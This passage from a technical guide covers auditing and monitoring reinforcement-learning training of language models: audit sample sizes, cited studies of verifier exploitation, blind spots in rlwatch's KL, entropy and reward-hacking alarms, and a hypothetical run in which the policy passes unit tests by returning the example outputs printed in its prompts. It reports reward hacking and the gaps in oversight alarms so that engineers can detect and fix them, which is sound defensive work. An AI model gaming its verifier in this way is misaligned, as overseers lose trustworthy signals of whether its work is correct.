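If all 59 audited responses are correct, the engineers can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 5 percent, but they can't conclude that it is zero. Measuring the rate takes more audits than detecting a problem. If 3 of the 59 are wrong, the 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 14 percent. Estimating a rate near 20 percent to within 5 percentage points takes about 246 audits.

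The calculation assumes that responses are chosen randomly and independently, and that the auditor catches every wrong one. Rollouts for the same prompt often share a mistake, so it is safer to take one accepted response from each of 59 prompts. If auditors recognise only 80 percent of wrong responses, a true rate of 5 percent looks like 4 percent, and the required sample rises to 74. The sample should also come from the current policy.

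Knowing where errors are likely to occur reduces the number of audits needed. Helff and colleagues found that shortcuts were concentrated in difficult tasks. If the hardest quarter of accepted responses contains all the errors, an overall error rate of 5 percent means a rate of 20 percent in that quarter, and 14 audits there would be enough. Some audits should still cover the other responses, in case they contain errors too.

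Auditors should also record which mistakes recur. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a small model on 64 single-digit multiplication problems with a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each. They kept the number of accepted errors fixed and varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, about 13 percent of the model's accepted responses were wrong. When each wrong answer was accepted on only one problem, training reduced this to 2.5 percent, because the verifier penalised that answer on the other problems and the model used the same weights for all of them. When every problem accepted the same wrong answer, the average after training was 16 percent. But one of the ten runs collapsed and the median was 11 percent, so the average alone is weak evidence that training made the error more common.

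The paper also compares ways to repair the verifier, and two patches that removed the same number of errors led to true accuracies up to 38 points apart. Engineers should therefore first patch the verifier to reject the wrong answers that the model already gives on many prompts, even if other gaps account for just as many errors.

Verifiers can be tested before training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* gives each verifier pairs of explanations whose true scores are known and measures how often it scores the worse one higher, counting ties as half. A verifier that checked only the final decision had an error rate of 50.4 percent, no better than chance. In training, its reward reached the maximum almost at once, 137 of 150 steps provided no learning signal, and the true score barely changed. The verifier that rewarded long lists of features had an error rate of 20.8 percent. Together with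 a short trial run, this audit predicted the type of failure in later experiments, but the size of the damage varied too much to predict.

### Alarm rules and their blind spots

Engineers use automatic alarms because nobody can watch every curve all the time. *Detectors*, in the documentation for the open-source monitoring tool rlwatch, lists typical rules. The tool compares the current KL with the mean and standard deviation of the last 100 steps. It issues a warning when KL is more than 3 standard deviations above the mean and a critical alert at 4.5.

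This rule can't detect a steady rise. If KL grows by $d$ per step, the newest of 100 values is $49.5d$ above their mean. Their standard deviation is

$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{100^2-1}{12}} \approx 28.9\,d$$

The newest value is therefore 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, whatever the size of $d$. If KL rises ten times faster, the standard deviation is also ten times larger. Even a KL that doubles every 20 steps, and so grows 32-fold over the window, reaches only about 2.8 standard deviations, just below the threshold. A sudden jump does set off the alarm, but the new values soon raise the window's mean and standard deviation. If KL jumps by 10 standard deviations and stays there, the alarm stops after about ten steps.

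rlwatch's *KL divergence explosion* acknowledges that the default setting misses slow drift, and it offers a fixed baseline, which stops updating once the first window is full. If KL rises steadily from the start and the baseline covers the first 100 steps, the warning comes at step 138 and the critical alert at step 181. The fixed baseline isn't the default, for the sake of compatibility with older versions. It also produces more false alarms, because KL rises in healthy runs too.

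von Csefalvay uses a fixed limit of 0.5 for KL and also tracks its slope over the last 50 logged values. The fixed limit depends heavily on the scale of the log. If KL is a sum over the response, 0.5 nats is less than the 1.36 needed to raise accuracy from 10 to 80 percent, so every useful run would set off the alarm. If KL is an average per token, 0.5 nats means 500 nats over a 1,000-token response, which is very late for a warning. The slope does detect steady drift. His measure of acceleration, however, subtracts the average of the first half of the window from that of the second, so it is positive for any steady rise.

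The default entropy alarm has a similar problem of scale. rlwatch's *Entropy collapse* describes an alarm that counts consecutive steps with entropy below a threshold, which is 1.0 by default. The tool issues a warning after 25 such steps and a critical alert after 50. Jin and colleagues' model started at 0.366, so both alerts would have come before any collapse. Neither can fire again until entropy rises above the threshold, so the tool would have issued no further alerts as entropy fell to 0.018.

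rlwatch's reward-hacking alarm suits learned reward models better than verifiers that give only 0 or 1. It goes off when the variance of the rewards triples, or when a statistical test finds that the rewards form two clusters. Rewards of 0 and 1 form two clusters in any run that has both successes and failures. Their variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the acceptance rate, and can't exceed 0.25. A run that starts with 10 percent acceptance has a variance of 0.09, which can never triple. A run that starts at 5 percent will triple its variance when acceptance reaches about 17 percent, even if every accepted response is correct.

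For GRPO, von Csefalvay considers the standard deviation of rewards within each group the most important number, and he suggests a warning when its average falls below 0.05. With eight rollouts and rewards of 0 or 1, any group with mixed results has a standard deviation of at least 0.33, so an average of 0.05 means that at most about 15 percent of groups still provide a learning signal. The warning helps detect when the policy has stopped learning, but it can't show whether the policy has solved the problems or exploited the verifier.

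Averages can also hide problems in a small part of the data. Microsoft (2026) describes long training runs of tool-using agents in which updates became unstable in contexts that followed a tool call, while the overall loss, reward, entropy and KL stayed steady. If 1 percent of tokens are in such contexts and their average KL rises from 0.02 to 1.0, the overall average rises by only about 0.01. Separate curves for tool-related tokens, or for the highest 1 percent of values, would show the change.

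### Reading the four curves together

Several curves narrow down the possible explanations better than one. In the table, holdout accuracy means the score from the verifier used in training.

| Entropy | KL to the reference | Training reward | Holdout accuracy | Possible explanations | Next check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls, then levels off | Rises slowly | Rises | Rises | Healthy learning, or an exploit that works on any prompt | Audit 59 accepted responses |
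| Near zero | Steady | Levels off well below its maximum | Flat | Collapse before the policy has solved the problems | Share of groups with equal rewards; pass@k |
| Falls or steady | Steady | Near its maximum | Flat | Stored answers, an exploit tied to training problems, or an unsuitable holdout | Audit; new numbers; a second holdout |
| Steady | Steady | At its maximum within a few steps | Flat | A verifier that is too easy to satisfy | Compare the verifier's scores on good and bad responses |
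| Steady | Isolated spikes | Steady | Steady | Rare tokens that distort the KL estimate | Exact KL at the affected positions |
| Rises | Rises fast | Falls | Falls | Unstable updates, or too strong an entropy bonus | Compare the sampling and training engines; count unfinished responses |

The first row is the most important, because a successful run can have the same curves as one in which the model has thoroughly exploited the verifier. Every run therefore needs regular audits, even if it looks healthy.

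### A hypothetical run from warning to response

In a hypothetical run, a team trains a model on programming problems, with unit tests as the verifier and no KL penalty. It grades the holdout with the same kind of tests.

| Step | Entropy | KL per token | Training reward | Holdout accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 400 | 0.16 | 0.020 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
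| 600 | 0.14 | 0.030 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The first warning comes at step 138, from a KL alarm with a fixed baseline. An alarm with a rolling baseline would not have fired. KL has risen smoothly, so a few rare tokens can't explain the rise, and both reward and holdout accuracy are improving. The team audits 59 accepted responses and finds 2 wrong, which is compatible with an error rate from under 1 to about 12 percent. They let the run continue.

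At step 600, the team audits another 59 responses as scheduled and finds 21 wrong. To check whether correctness has fallen, the team extends this audit to 300 responses and also audits 300 stored responses from step 400. The error rate is 10 percent at step 400 and 35 percent at step 600. Reward rose from 0.66 to 0.80 between these steps, but the share of correct responses fell from 0.66 × 0.90 = 59 percent to 0.80 × 0.65 = 52 percent. The 95 percent interval for this drop is about 2.5 to 12 points. With only 59 audited responses at each step, the same drop could easily have been due to chance.

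Most of the wrong programs have the same flaw. The prompts print a few example inputs with their outputs, and the unit tests reuse those examples, so the policy has learned to write functions that return the printed outputs. The holdout prompts also print their examples, and a quarter of the accepted holdout programs copy the printed outputs, which puts true holdout accuracy at about 51 percent. The policy has never seen the holdout problems, so stored answers can't explain the copying.

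rlwatch's *Playbook* recommends a stronger KL penalty and a lower learning rate after a KL alarm. For reward hacking, it warns that a lower learning rate only delays the exploit. A KL penalty would not single out the exploit here either. If the starting model used the trick in 1 percent of its responses, raising that to 28 percent takes at least 0.7 nats per response. At 400 tokens per response, the policy has already moved 12 nats, so a penalty strong enough to block the trick would block most of the useful learning as well.

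The team instead repairs the verifier by generating new test inputs that don't appear in the prompts and computing the expected outputs with trusted solutions. On the 300 audited responses from step 600, the new tests reject 103 of the 105 wrong programs and accept all 195 correct ones. The team then returns to the checkpoint from step 200, before the trick had spread far, and resumes training with an audit every 100 steps. At step 600 of the new run, training reward is 0.63 and the audit finds 1 wrong response in 59. About 62 percent of all responses are therefore correct, compared with 52 percent at the same step of the first run.
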